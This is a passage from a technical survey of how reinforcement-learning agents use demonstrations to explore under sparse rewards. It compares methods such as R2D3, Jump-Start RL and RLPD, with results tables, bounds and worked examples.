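| Stacking three blocks | 5% | 4% | 8% | 25% | 38% |

The third column shows that extra critics explain only a small part of the gain. On another task, which involves turning a block in a robot hand, the Q-filter with ten critics did slightly better than SPReD-E (86% against 83%). Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that the demonstrations can slow SPReD's later progress on tasks that need great dexterity.

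The Q-filter's 5% on two blocks is hard to reconcile with the 99% that Nair and colleagues reported. The experiments used different demonstrations and learning algorithms, and the earlier figure is the best result at any point in training rather than after a fixed number of steps. The size of SPReD's advantage may therefore depend heavily on how well the researchers set up the Q-filter.

Poor demonstrations test a filter more directly. In one pick-and-place experiment, the demonstrations were one expert recording and 99 random ones. An agent using the Q-filter did worse than one with no demonstrations, while both versions of SPReD remained effective.

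Adjusting the overall weight of the BC loss may not be enough if every recorded action still counts equally. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this problem in agents that learn entirely from recorded data. Its method adjusts the overall strength of imitation automatically but did less well on tasks with very sparse rewards. Giving more weight to actions with a higher estimated advantage consistently improved the results.

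### Using the demonstrator's consistency

The amount of imitation can also depend on how consistently people act. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that people picked up a decorative knot in much the same way each time but varied much more in the parts of the task that needed precision. Their method, SiLRI, fits a model to the human actions and limits how far the actor can move from the model's average action, β(s):

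$$\lVert \pi(s) - \beta(s) \rVert \le \kappa\, \sigma_\beta(s)$$

Here σ_β(s) is the spread of the human actions in that state and κ is a constant. If κ is 2, the actor can move 0.1 away where the spread is 0.05, and 0.6 away where it is 0.3. A separate network learns how strongly to enforce the limit in each state.

SiLRI and HIL-SERL both let a person take over during training, but only SiLRI limits how far the agent can depart from the person's actions. On real robots, SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time that HIL-SERL needed, a saving of 18 minutes. The limit is tighter where the person acts more consistently, and it doesn't depend on the critic, which is an advantage early in training. However, consistent demonstrations can still be poor. If a demonstrator always lowers a plug slowly, the limit will be tight and the agent will have little freedom to speed up.

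A person may also be consistent in one part of a movement but not in another, such as always lifting the plug to the same height but varying its sideways position. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a separate limit for each dimension of the action. It leaves a large pretrained robot model unchanged and learns small adjustments to the model's actions, with limits based on how people corrected those actions. Across three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for RLT, an earlier method that treats all corrections as equally reliable.

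Of the real tasks, only cloth alignment used a dense reward; the others rewarded only completion. In one of those, hanging a snack packet on a rack, the pretrained model had a 0% success rate, compared with 85% after training with BEE and 21.7% with RLT. SiLRI was not among the baselines, so the results don't show how much BEE gained from having a separate limit for each dimension.

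## What demonstrations change about exploration

BC losses and Q-filters control how closely the agent copies the demonstrator. But an agent can also benefit from demonstrations without copying them, as DDPGfD did. This could happen in three ways. In the plug task, the recordings include the success reward, so the critic can learn from it before the robot first succeeds. The robot may also spend more time in useful places, such as around the socket opening, where a chance movement can seat the plug. Finally, the recordings may raise the value of each demonstrated move, which would guide the robot at every step much as a shaping reward would.

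When an agent replays demonstrations, these effects feed into each other. The recorded reward raises the Q-values of the earlier moves, so the agent prefers those moves and reaches the socket more often. To tell the effects apart, an experiment has to supply one without the others:

| Possible benefit | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Seeing the success reward | Store only the rewarded transitions and leave out the moves that led to them |
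| Visiting useful states | Start attempts from demonstrated states, but keep the recordings out of the training data |
| Guidance at every step | Start two agents from the same states and give only one of them the demonstrated actions or their values |

If an agent that starts from demonstrated states learns as well as one that replays whole demonstrations, the demonstrations helped mainly by getting the agent to those states. If also giving the agent the demonstrated actions makes it learn much faster, then being shown what to do helped too. Researchers can also observe what agents do before they earn any reward.

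### R2D3 and the Hard-Eight tasks

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019), in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, looked for this early behaviour in R2D3, a version of DQN with a recurrent network. The network carries a memory from step to step, so the agent can act on things it can no longer see. R2D3 runs 256 copies of the agent in parallel, which act at random between 0.07% and 40% of the time.

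R2D3 keeps demonstrations and the agent's own experience in separate buffers, with prioritised replay in each. Each of the 32 sequences in a batch comes from the demonstrations with probability ρ, the demonstration ratio. Because this choice is random, ρ can be smaller than 1/32. Each sequence has 80 steps. The first 40 only rebuild the network's memory, and the last 40 train the network with 5-step returns. R2D3 has no imitation loss, so the demonstrated actions affect the agent only through its Q-values.

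The R2D3 team tested the agent on the Hard-Eight suite, a set of eight tasks the team designed. The agent moves through 3D rooms, sees them in first person, and chooses among 46 actions. Colours, shapes and positions change in every episode, so repeating a recorded sequence of actions doesn't work. The main reward comes from a large apple, and collecting it ends the episode. In seven of the tasks, this is the only positive reward.

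| Task | What the agent has to do | R2D3 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | Knock a ball off a tall stand with a bat, then touch the ball to a sensor | Beat the average demonstrator |
| Drawbridge | Choose a route across platforms, with one key object on each | Beat the average demonstrator |
| Navigate Cubes | Dig through a wall of blocks and find a ramp | Beat the average demonstrator |
| Wall Sensor | Touch a key object to a sensor on the wall | Beat the average demonstrator |
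| Push Blocks | Push the block that matches a sensor's colour into a recess | Learned |
| Wall Sensor Stack | Stack two objects so that one keeps touching the sensor | Learned, using a bug |
| Remember Sensor | Fetch a block that matches a sensor at the other end of a hallway | Not learned |
| Throw Across | Throw one key object over a gap and carry another around it | Not learned |

Three people recorded 100 demonstrations per task, and the agents trained for at least 10 billion steps, with five runs per task. R2D2, which is R2D3 without demonstrations, earned no positive reward on any of the eight tasks. Behaviour cloning and an agent that the team calls DQfD also learned none of them. This DQfD agent was R2D3 with a non-recurrent network, and the team describes no margin loss or pre-training for it. Its failure therefore shows that memory mattered, but provides little evidence about the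 losses used in the original DQfD.

R2D3 failed at two tasks, Throw Across and Remember Sensor, and more data fixed the first. The demonstrators had succeeded at Throw Across only 54% of the time, but every run solved it after the team added 30 more demonstrations. On Remember Sensor, changing the agent's memory and the length of each action led it to fetch a random block, which occasionally solved the task.

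### Small demonstration ratios worked best

Gulcehre and colleagues then trained 120 agents, five for each combination of four demonstration ratios and the six tasks that R2D3 had learned. They counted an agent as successful if it collected the large apple in at least 75% of its last 25 episodes.

Lower demonstration ratios tended to do better. A ratio of 1/256 was best on Baseball, Navigate Cubes, Push Blocks and Wall Sensor Stack, while all four ratios did about equally well on the other two tasks. At 1/256, only about one batch in eight contains a demonstration, but the demonstrations were still essential, since the agent with a ratio of zero never earned a positive reward.

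The team suggests that higher ratios may overfit to the recordings, which cover few of the possible room layouts. The result also fits the idea that demonstrations mainly lead the agent to useful places, which might require only occasional replay. But it doesn't rule out that demonstrations guide the agent at every step, because even rare replay can raise the Q-values of all the demonstrated moves. The 1/256 ratio is also not a general rule, since Nair and colleagues used 11% for stacking blocks.

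### What the agents did before earning a reward

In Push Blocks, R2D3 began to learn from its own rewards only after about 20 billion steps, but it already behaved differently from R2D2 after 5 billion. R2D2 wandered around the room at random and rarely pushed a block. R2D3 spent more time away from the walls, in the area with the blocks and the sensor, and moved the blocks much more.

By 12 billion steps, R2D3 was pushing blocks into the recess with reasonable success, but it had not yet learned that the colour had to match the sensor. Pushing in a block of the wrong colour makes the episode impossible to win. The demonstrations had made the agent tend to push blocks into the recess before it learned when doing so earns a reward.

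In the Baseball task, the researchers measured how often each agent completed the steps towards the goal. After 0.5 billion steps of training, no agent had earned a reward in 200 test episodes, but the R2D3 agents were already picking up and raising the bat. The R2D2 agents rarely touched the bat, and did so even less as training went on. By 4 billion steps, three of the five R2D3 agents earned the reward in almost every episode, and they later became more efficient than the demonstrators. The other two were stuck at knocking the ball off its stand.

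This is good evidence that demonstrations change where the agent goes and what it tries there. However, R2D3 has no separate exploration rule that could send the agent to the bat. The agent picks up the bat because replay has raised the Q-value of doing so, so the extra visits to useful states result from guidance at every step. Deleting the demonstrations once the agent succeeds regularly would show whether it still needs them, but Gulcehre and colleagues did not try this.

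### The exploited bug

In Wall Sensor Stack, the door is meant to stay open only while a key object touches the sensor. The demonstrators all stacked the two objects so that one stayed against the sensor while they walked through. R2D3 learned to exploit a sensor bug that no demonstration used. Pressing an object against the sensor in a precise way kept the sensor active after the object had moved away.

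Reward rose in only one of the five runs on this task and stayed flat in the rest. After the team fixed the bug, the agent learned to stack the objects properly. The demonstrations showed stacking both before and after the fix, but the agent learned whichever behaviour the environment rewarded.

The reward, not the demonstrations, therefore determined what the agent finally optimised. The demonstrations may still have helped it find the bug, because they drew it towards handling key objects near the sensor. An imitation loss would probably have made the exploit harder to learn, but it would also hinder legitimate improvements, such as the more efficient play in Baseball.

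### The same tasks without demonstrations

The Hard-Eight tasks don't necessarily require demonstrations, even though R2D2 scores zero on them. In *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022), the agent learns to predict what it will see next and earns a curiosity bonus where its predictions are wrong, which draws it towards objects and events it can't yet predict.

A single agent trained on all eight tasks without demonstrations did well on five. It beat the human scores on four, including Throw Across, which R2D3 could not learn from the original 100 demonstrations. It did poorly on Push Blocks and Remember Sensor. A later agent in *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) beat human performance on six tasks, including Push Blocks.

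The curiosity bonus contains no information about how a person solves the task, so better exploration was enough for most of the suite. Two older curiosity methods that Guo and colleagues tried earned no positive score on most of the tasks, so the kind of exploration also matters. The comparison with R2D3 isn't exact, because BYOL-Explore uses a different learning algorithm and adds its own reward.

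### Starting from demonstrated states

Starting an agent's attempts partway through a demonstration can also help it explore, as Hosu and Rebedea did in Atari and Nair and colleagues did in block stacking. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, turned this into a complete method that leaves the demonstrated actions out of the training loss. The agent starts near the end of the recording, for example one jump away from the key. Once at least 20% of its attempts match or beat the demonstrator's score from that point, the starting point moves a little earlier. Training ends when the agent can start from the beginning of the game.

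Starting the learner from states along a demonstration avoids the exponential number of steps that random exploration needs. Schaul and colleagues' Blind Cliffwalk is a chain of two-way choices. With 25 states, a learner that always starts at the beginning needs on the order of 2²⁵ steps, or 34 million, to find the reward. If it starts one step from the end and moves its starting point back after each success, it only has to find one new action at a time and needs on the order of 25² steps, or 625, in total.

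In Montezuma's Revenge, random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen trained an agent from a single demonstration worth 71,500 points, and it learned to score 74,500. It collected more diamonds than the demonstrator and used a key that reappears after a while, which they had not known about. As with R2D3's bug, the demonstration helped the agent reach places where it could learn, but the agent learned what to do there from the reward.

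The result came from one training run that took two weeks on 128 graphics processors. When the researchers made the agent repeat its previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000. The method also performed much worse on Gravitar and Pitfall.

In *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Aphale and Singh (2026) tested more cleanly whether access to useful states is enough, by keeping the reward and learning algorithm fixed and changing only where training attempts began. The table gives the median success rate at the end of training, always measured from the normal start.

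| Task | Normal starts only | With easier starts |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 62% | 63% |
| Large maze | 19% | 30% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 46% | 95% |
| Crossing several rooms | 0% | 100% |
| Lifting a block to a target in the air | 0% | 100% |
| Pick-and-place (Meta-World) | 2% | 73% |

In the medium maze, easier starts made learning much faster but didn't change the final result. In the last three tasks, no run succeeded without easier starts, even though the two robot-arm tasks already used Hindsight Experience Replay. These agents received no demonstrated actions, so visiting the right states was enough. The easier starts came from hand-built state sequences or from paths generated by planners and scripted controllers, so the experiments don't test human recordings.

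Demonstrated states may also cover too little of the state space. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compares starts taken from 100 demonstrations with a wide range of computer-generated starts, including many different grasps. The agent with demonstrated starts made some progress when the object always began in nearly the same place, but struggled when the starting area was 300 times as large. The agent with varied starts succeeded in the larger area. An agent that also earned a bonus for following a demonstration struggled too, so the bonus didn't make up for the missing coverage. All the agents received distance rewards as well as the success reward, so the rewards were not purely sparse.

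*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) describes a less demanding method that needs to restore only the first state of each demonstration. It then gives the agent intermediate goals from the demonstration, chosen to match what the agent can already do.

### Letting a guide policy act first

Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, avoid restoring states by having a fixed guide policy act for the first h steps of each attempt. The guide can come from behaviour cloning, and the learning policy acts for the remaining steps. At first h covers almost the whole attempt, and it falls to zero as the learner improves. In the plug task, the guide might carry the plug to the socket and leave the learner to work out the insertion. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that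 this in effect gives the learner easier starting states.

The guide doesn't have to be good at the task, but it has to reach the right states. Uchendu and colleagues express this as a limit on a ratio:

$$\frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s)}{d_h^{\pi^g}(s)} \le C \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and step } h$$

The numerator is the probability that the best policy is in state s at step h, and the denominator is the same probability for the guide. If the best policy is at the socket opening at step 15 in 80% of attempts and the guide is there in 20%, C must be at least 4. If the guide is never there at step 15, no finite C is large enough.

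Under this condition, they prove that a simplified version of the method falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to

$$\frac{C\, H^{5/2}\, S^{1/2} A}{T^{1/2}}$$

where H is the number of steps in an attempt, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the amount of training. If S stays fixed, doubling the length of the task multiplies the training needed under this bound by 2⁵, or 32. With ε-greedy exploration and no guide, the worst case grows exponentially with length.

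Their experiments directly compare demonstration replay with and without a guide. In both cases, QT-Opt, a Q-learning method for camera-based grasping, started with the demonstrations in its replay buffer. The reward was sparse, and each agent practised for up to 100,000 steps.

| Task and number of demonstrations | Imitation only | QT-Opt with replay | QT-Opt with a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift any object, 20 | 19% | 0% | 91% |
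| Lift any object, 200 | 23% | 92% | 92% |
| Lift a chosen object, 20 | 5% | 29% | 54% |
| Lift a chosen object, 200 | 16% | 44% | 52% |
| Lift a chosen object, 2,000 | 30% | 15% | 52% |

With 20 demonstrations, the cloned policy lifted an object in only one attempt in five, but using it as a guide was enough to raise the learner's success rate from 0% to 91%. With 200 demonstrations, replay worked as well as the guide on the easier task. QT-Opt started with the demonstrations in its buffer, but it had no imitation loss and no fixed demonstration ratio to keep it sampling them, so the results don't show that a guide beats demonstration replay in general.

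Choosing h at random for each attempt gave nearly the same final success rates as reducing it gradually, but early learning was slower. Uchendu and colleagues conclude that reaching good states matters more than the order in which the learner reaches them, but Salimans and Chen found that moving the start back gradually was vital. Task length may explain the difference, since Salimans and Chen's demonstration lasted about 15 minutes.

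Guidance can also help without controlling where the agent goes. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) let a large pretrained robot model suggest movements during early training, but never control the robot. An extra loss term encourages the learner to move in the suggested direction, regardless of speed, and switches off once the reward starts to improve. On several simulated tasks, this more than halved the practice needed. The paper doesn't compare this method with a guide policy that acts first, so it's unclear which helps more.

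### Faster learning or learning at all

Random exploration would eventually find any success that the available actions can produce, so in principle a demonstration only makes the first success happen sooner. This fits the medium maze, where agents with and without easier starts performed equally well in the end, and most Atari games, where the agent without demonstrations caught up with DQfD or overtook it.

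R2D2, which trains without demonstrations, never reached the large apple in any Hard-Eight task, despite at least 10 billion steps on each. On these tasks, demonstrations determined whether an agent learned at all within any practical amount of training.

But whether an agent scores zero depends on how it explores as well as on the task. Agents with curiosity bonuses solved most of the tasks on which R2D2 scored nothing, so demonstrations were one of several ways to solve the exploration problem in those tasks.

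Finding a success early doesn't guarantee a good final policy. Nair and colleagues' agent replayed complete demonstrations, but when trained without a behavior-cloning loss, it didn't finish its four-block towers.

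## RLPD: equal sampling without an imitation loss

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary off-policy learning could make good use of recordings without an imitation loss or pre-training, after a few changes to the sampling and the critic. Their method, RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), accepts any recorded transitions with reward labels, from a handful of expert demonstrations to large collections of poor attempts.

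### The algorithm, step by step

RLPD builds on soft actor-critic (SAC). Like DDPG, SAC trains a critic and an actor on replayed transitions, but its actor outputs a probability distribution over actions and earns a bonus for keeping that distribution broad. RLPD runs as follows:

1. The agent loads the prior data into one buffer and creates an empty buffer for its own transitions. Ten critics and one actor start with random weights.
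2. The actor chooses an action, and the agent stores the resulting transition in its own buffer.
3. The agent draws 128 transitions at random from each buffer and combines them into a batch of 256. Ball and colleagues call this symmetric sampling.
4. It picks one or two of the ten target critics at random and uses them to calculate a target for each transition.
5. All ten critics move towards that target, and each target critic moves 0.5% of the way towards its own critic.
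6. The agent repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has made 20 updates, then updates the actor once on the last batch and takes its next action.

Leaving out the entropy term, the target in step 4 is

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i \in Z} Q'_i(s', \tilde a'), \qquad \tilde a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

where Z is the set of target critics picked for this update and ã′ is an action that the current actor chooses in the next state. The same formula applies to both halves of the batch. The actor's weights then move in the direction that increases

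$$\frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} Q_i(s, \tilde a) - \alpha \log \pi(\tilde a \mid s)$$

The demonstrator's action doesn't appear in the actor's formula, so a demonstration can influence the actor only by changing the critics' estimates, as in DDPGfD.

With twenty updates per step, RLPD draws 2,560 transitions from the prior data for every action the agent takes. If that data consisted of the 2,500 transitions from the plug demonstrations, the agent would replay each one about once per step. Repeated updates can therefore carry the success reward back to earlier states before the robot has practised much.

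### A misprinted sign

SAC normally includes the entropy bonus in the critic's target as well:

$$y = r + \gamma \left( \min_{i \in Z} Q'_i(s', \tilde a') - \alpha \log \pi(\tilde a' \mid s') \right)$$

Suppose α is 0.1. If the actor's distribution is wide and gives ã′ a probability density of 0.2, the logarithm is −1.61, and multiplying it by −α gives a bonus of 0.16. If the distribution is narrow and the density is 5, the same term is a penalty of 0.16.

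The published pseudocode for RLPD has a plus sign here, which would penalise varied actions. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the actor's formula in the same pseudocode has a minus sign and the paper defines the objective as reward plus entropy. The tutorial *Soft Actor-Critic* also subtracts the term. *Advantage-Aligned Active Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) develops a more selective way to draw from RLPD's two buffers. Its pseudocode repeats the plus sign, but it gives the standard critic loss with a minus sign.

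The sign doesn't affect RLPD's results on sparse rewards, because Ball and colleagues left the entropy term out of the critic's target in those tasks. Including it hurt performance on the hardest of them. They don't explain why, but the size of the bonus may matter. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 per step has a discounted sum of 1 over an endless attempt, the same as a success reward of 1. In a maze where reaching the goal ends the attempt, the critic could then assign as much value to wandering indefinitely as to reaching the goal.

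### The bound from layer normalisation

RLPD has no imitation loss, so it needs another way to deal with high Q-value estimates for untried actions. When Ball and colleagues combined symmetric sampling with ordinary SAC, the Q-values sometimes diverged. An overestimate for an untried action raised the target for the action before it, and because the same network produces all the estimates, training on that target could raise the original overestimate too.

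Their remedy is layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a network layer each time the network runs. Let ψ(s, a) be the normalised outputs of the critic's last hidden layer and w the weights that turn them into a Q-value. Before applying the weights, the network replaces negative outputs with zero, an operation called relu. Then

$$|Q(s,a)| = \left| w^\top \mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a)) \right| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a)) \rVert \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \psi(s,a) \rVert$$

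The first inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The second holds because replacing a vector's entries with zero can't make it longer. Layer normalisation fixes the length of ψ, so the right-hand side doesn't depend on the state or action.

Ball and colleagues give the final bound as ‖w‖, which assumes that ψ has a length of at most 1. The usual form of layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the outputs and divides by their standard deviation, which gives a length of √d for d outputs. RLPD's layers have 256 outputs, so the bound is 16‖w‖ before any learned rescaling, although the constant doesn't affect the argument.

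Suppose a layer has four outputs, and a demonstrated action produces 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2.24, so layer normalisation turns them into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A ReLU then sets the negative values to zero. If every weight in the final layer is 0.5, the Q-value is 0.5 × (0.45 + 1.34), or about 0.89. Now suppose an untried action produces 200, 400, 600 and 800. Its Q-value would be 100 times that of the demonstrated action without normalisation, but with normalisation the two Q-values are the same.

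Ball and colleagues also trained small networks to predict a point's distance from the centre of a circle of radius 0.5. Outside the circle, where there was no training data, an ordinary network's predictions grew without limit, while those of a network with layer normalisation stayed bounded.

The bound applies equally to demonstrated and untried actions, so it doesn't constrain the policy to the data. The agent can still try an action with a high estimated value and learn from the result, whether that is a failed twist or a direct push that seats the plug. DQfD's margin loss would keep pushing down the value estimates for both actions.

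However, layer normalisation doesn't make the estimates correct. Twisting could still have a higher estimate than the demonstrated move, and the bound rises if training increases the weights.

### Ten critics

Performing 20 updates per step can make the critic overfit the data in the buffers. Ball and colleagues compared three safeguards: weight decay (similar to DDPGfD's L2 penalty), dropout and an ensemble of critics. The ensemble worked best overall. Dropout did well on a dense-reward walking task but not on difficult sparse-reward tasks, and weight decay did worse than the ensemble on every type of task.

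When RLPD picks two target critics, it uses the lower of their two estimates. This equals the average of the estimates minus half the difference between them, so the target falls further below the average when the estimates differ more, as they often do for untried actions. If the estimates for twisting the plug are 2 and 0.4, the target uses 0.4 instead of the average of 1.2.

This caution can be excessive when the reward is far away. If the lower estimate is 1% below the average at every step, the value of a reward 200 steps away shrinks by 87% on top of the discount. In the largest maze, RLPD did worse with the lower of two estimates than with a single randomly chosen critic.

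### Results on 21 tasks

Ball and colleagues tested RLPD on 21 simulated tasks in which the agent receives exact positions and velocities, with ten runs per task. Only nine of the tasks have sparse rewards:

| Tasks | Prior data | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Adroit: spinning a pen, opening a door and moving a ball with a robot hand (3) | A few human demonstrations and many attempts by a policy that imitated them | Sparse |
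| AntMaze: walking a four-legged robot through a maze (6) | Imperfect journeys through the maze | Sparse |
| Walking and running (12) | Attempts at various levels of skill | Dense |

"Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data" compares RLPD with the best earlier method for each group of tasks. For Adroit and AntMaze, that method was IQL with fine-tuning, which first trains on the recorded data and then continues online. RLPD matched or beat the earlier results in all three groups. It started untrained but caught up with the pre-trained agents after roughly 10,000 online steps.

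On the Adroit door task, RLPD scored 2.5 times as high as the best earlier method. The score is the percentage of time steps in which the door counts as open, so it measures speed as well as success. A policy that always opens the door after 60 of 100 steps scores 40, while one that always opens it after 20 scores 80, even though both succeed every time. The 2.5-fold gain doesn't mean that RLPD succeeded 2.5 times as often.

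The AntMaze scores are ordinary success rates. RLPD was the first method to solve essentially all six mazes, and it used less than a third of the environment steps allowed to earlier methods. None of the recorded trajectories was a good solution, so the agent had to combine useful parts of different ones. TD updates can do this because they pass value between any transitions that share a state. A behaviour-cloning policy cannot improve on the trajectories it copies in this way.

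The dense-reward tasks are a weaker test of the value of prior data. Ball and colleagues point out that agents can solve these tasks fairly quickly without such data because the tasks don't require difficult exploration.

### Learning from 22 demonstrations

The full Adroit dataset has 500 trajectories, most of them from the imitating policy. Ball and colleagues also trained RLPD on the 22 human demonstrations alone. This test is the most relevant to demonstration replay because it combines a sparse reward with few demonstrations, which leave most actions untried.

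RLPD still scored higher than earlier work, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the three tasks. Removing layer normalisation did much less damage on the full dataset, probably because the imitating policy's many attempts gave the critic some evidence about actions that the human demonstrators never took. With the full dataset, the results varied more between runs on the pen and door tasks, and the average score on the ball task rose slightly.

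This is strong evidence that an agent can learn a difficult sparse-reward task from a few demonstrations without an imitation loss. It doesn't show that such a loss is useless, because the experiment didn't test RLPD with one.

### Filling the buffer or sampling equally

The main comparison also includes SACfD, which adds the prior data to the agent's own buffer at the start and otherwise runs ordinary SAC. SACfD did worse than RLPD overall, but it also lacks RLPD's layer normalisation, larger group of critics and extra updates. Ball and colleagues therefore ran a separate test of two agents that differed only in how they used the prior data.

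When prior and online data share a single buffer, the fraction of samples that come from the prior data depends on the size of the prior dataset. After 100,000 online steps, that fraction is 2.4% with 2,500 prior transitions and 91% with a million. Symmetric sampling keeps it at 50% in both cases, which increases the influence of a small set of demonstrations and reduces the influence of a large one.

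Both effects appeared in the experiments. With only the human demonstrations, symmetric sampling helped the agent learn to spin the pen, because more transitions in each batch had a reward. On the door task, an agent with a single buffer explored just as well, but its results varied more between runs. In a dense-reward task with a lot of mediocre data, filling the buffer with that data helped at first but later hindered the agent, probably because too few of the transitions it trained on came from its current behaviour.

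Ball and colleagues varied the share of prior data in RLPD and found that performance changed little over a broad range. A share of 25% gave a slightly better final score on one walking task than an equal split did, but made learning slower and less consistent on sparse-reward tasks. The equal split isn't a general rule, since R2D3's best results came at far smaller ratios.

Training on 100% prior data worked badly. The agent still acted in the environment but never trained on the results, so they couldn't correct its value estimates for actions absent from the prior data.

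### Settings that depend on the task

RLPD avoids having to tune an imitation loss, but it has other settings that vary between groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Target critics | Entropy in the critic's target | Network layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit | Lower of two | No | 3 |
| AntMaze | One | No | 3 |
| Walking and running, exact positions | Lower of two | Yes | 2 |
| Walking and running, camera images | One | No | 2 |

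For a new task, Ball and colleagues recommend starting with the Adroit settings and then testing the number of target critics, the entropy term and the network size, in that order. Each test requires another training run. On a physical robot, these runs would add practice that the reported learning curves don't include.

The number of updates per step is also adjustable. Even with one update per step, layer normalisation was very effective in the mazes, which could be useful where computing power is limited. Using 20 updates made learning faster and more stable.

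### Action chunks and harder tasks

RLPD has since become a standard baseline, and newer methods do much better on some longer tasks. Li and colleagues tested RLPD, with and without five-action chunks, on 25 manipulation tasks with sparse rewards. Their method, QC, trains an imitation policy, samples several chunks from it, and executes the one with the highest critic value. The table gives success rates in per cent after a million steps of practice.

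| Tasks (five of each) | RLPD | RLPD with chunks | QC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 puzzle | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scene | 94 | 91 | 99 |
| Two cubes | 99 | 96 | 98 |
| Three cubes | 41 | 11 | 64 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 7 | 73 |
| All 25 | 67 | 61 | 86 |

RLPD scored 67% overall, compared with 58% for FQL, even though FQL was pretrained on the recordings. RLPD also matched QC with two cubes but never succeeded with four.

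Chunks alone didn't help RLPD, which suggests that QC's advantage depends on proposing sequences like those in the recordings. Adding a BC loss to RLPD with chunks also often gave poor results. Li and colleagues attribute this to the actor's distribution, which is a single bell curve. If half the recordings steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the middle of the curve points straight at the obstacle. QC's imitation policy can represent both routes.

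The recordings in these tasks show a robot handling objects without a particular goal. They aren't demonstrations of the tasks, so the four-cube results don't show how RLPD would perform with successful examples. Gireesh and colleagues compare RLPD with a method that uses long action chunks in open space and short ones near contact. Their RLPD figures match those of Li and colleagues, so they don't appear to come from an independent test.

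### Correcting a cloned policy

Another group of methods keeps most of RLPD but adds a cloned policy. Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, first train a policy on demonstrations and freeze it. A second, smaller network then learns a correction to each action:

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + a_{\text{res}}$$

If the cloned policy moves the plug at a speed of 0.6 and the correction is −0.1, the robot moves it at 0.5. The method, ResFiT, trains the correction with symmetric sampling, layer normalisation and random subsets of critics, all as in RLPD. It also uses 3-step returns and updates the actor less often than the critics.

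Ankile and colleagues tested RLPD on five simulated tasks using camera images, with a reward only for success and 300 or 1,000 demonstrations per task. With its default settings, RLPD couldn't solve the tasks that used two-handed robots. They then gave it the same image-processing network, 3-step returns and other improvements as ResFiT, so that the main difference between the two methods was ResFiT's cloned policy.

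On a task of fitting a square nut over a peg, only this tuned RLPD and ResFiT passed 90% success within 150,000 steps. On the three two-handed tasks, ResFiT reached near-perfect success, while the other methods either took longer or fell to zero. Tuned RLPD failed on the longest task, putting a pod into a coffee machine and closing the lid. On long tasks like this, a critic that learns well from demonstrations may still not be enough to get the agent to its first success. A cloned policy makes the agent's early attempts resemble the demonstrations.

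Once the cloned policy had learned from the demonstrations, replaying them seemed to matter less. On the coffee task, ResFiT appeared to do about as well without demonstrations in the buffer during practice. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) describes a similar method that never replays the original demonstrations. Instead, the method fills the expert buffer with 500 to 600 transitions from successful attempts by the cloned policy, with a person taking over when necessary.

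ResFiT's cloned policy also limits what the agent can learn. Ankile and colleagues acknowledge that small corrections can't produce a fundamentally different way of doing the task, which RLPD could in principle discover.

They also found that four updates per step gave most of the benefit of extra updates and that eight or more added little, although RLPD uses 20. Li and colleagues similarly found that increasing updates per step to five didn't speed up QC, although using ten critics instead of two improved its results.

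Camera images seem particularly hard to learn from when practice is limited. Ball and colleagues found that prior data helped RLPD learn from images, but their image-based tasks had dense rewards. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), RLPD was the second-best method on a simulated pushing task with exact positions and a dense reward. However, it had no successes on a physical robot with camera images and little practice. The paper attributes this failure to the amount of data needed to learn from images.

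### Whether to pre-train

Researchers still debate whether to start from random weights, as RLPD does. In *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025) confirm that pre-training can hurt performance. In one example, an agent trained from scratch with recorded data in its buffer did better than a pre-trained agent from the start of online training. In another, the agent trained from scratch started lower but later overtook the pre-trained one. They attribute the problem to inaccurate Q-values learned from recorded data alone, and improve the results by training an additional critic on both recorded and new data before fine-tuning the policy.

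Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *XQCfD*, argue that starting from scratch wastes the skill that cloning provides. Many agents that learn from demonstrations need millions of steps just to match a cloned policy. To keep the cloned actor from losing its skill, as Nair and colleagues' did, XQCfD pre-trains the critic as well, and the actor then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[ Q(s,a) \right] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left( \pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\Vert\, \pi_{BC}(\cdot \mid s) \right)$$

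The second term penalises the actor when its action probabilities differ from those of the cloned policy, π_BC. It replaces SAC's entropy bonus and works as an imitation loss.

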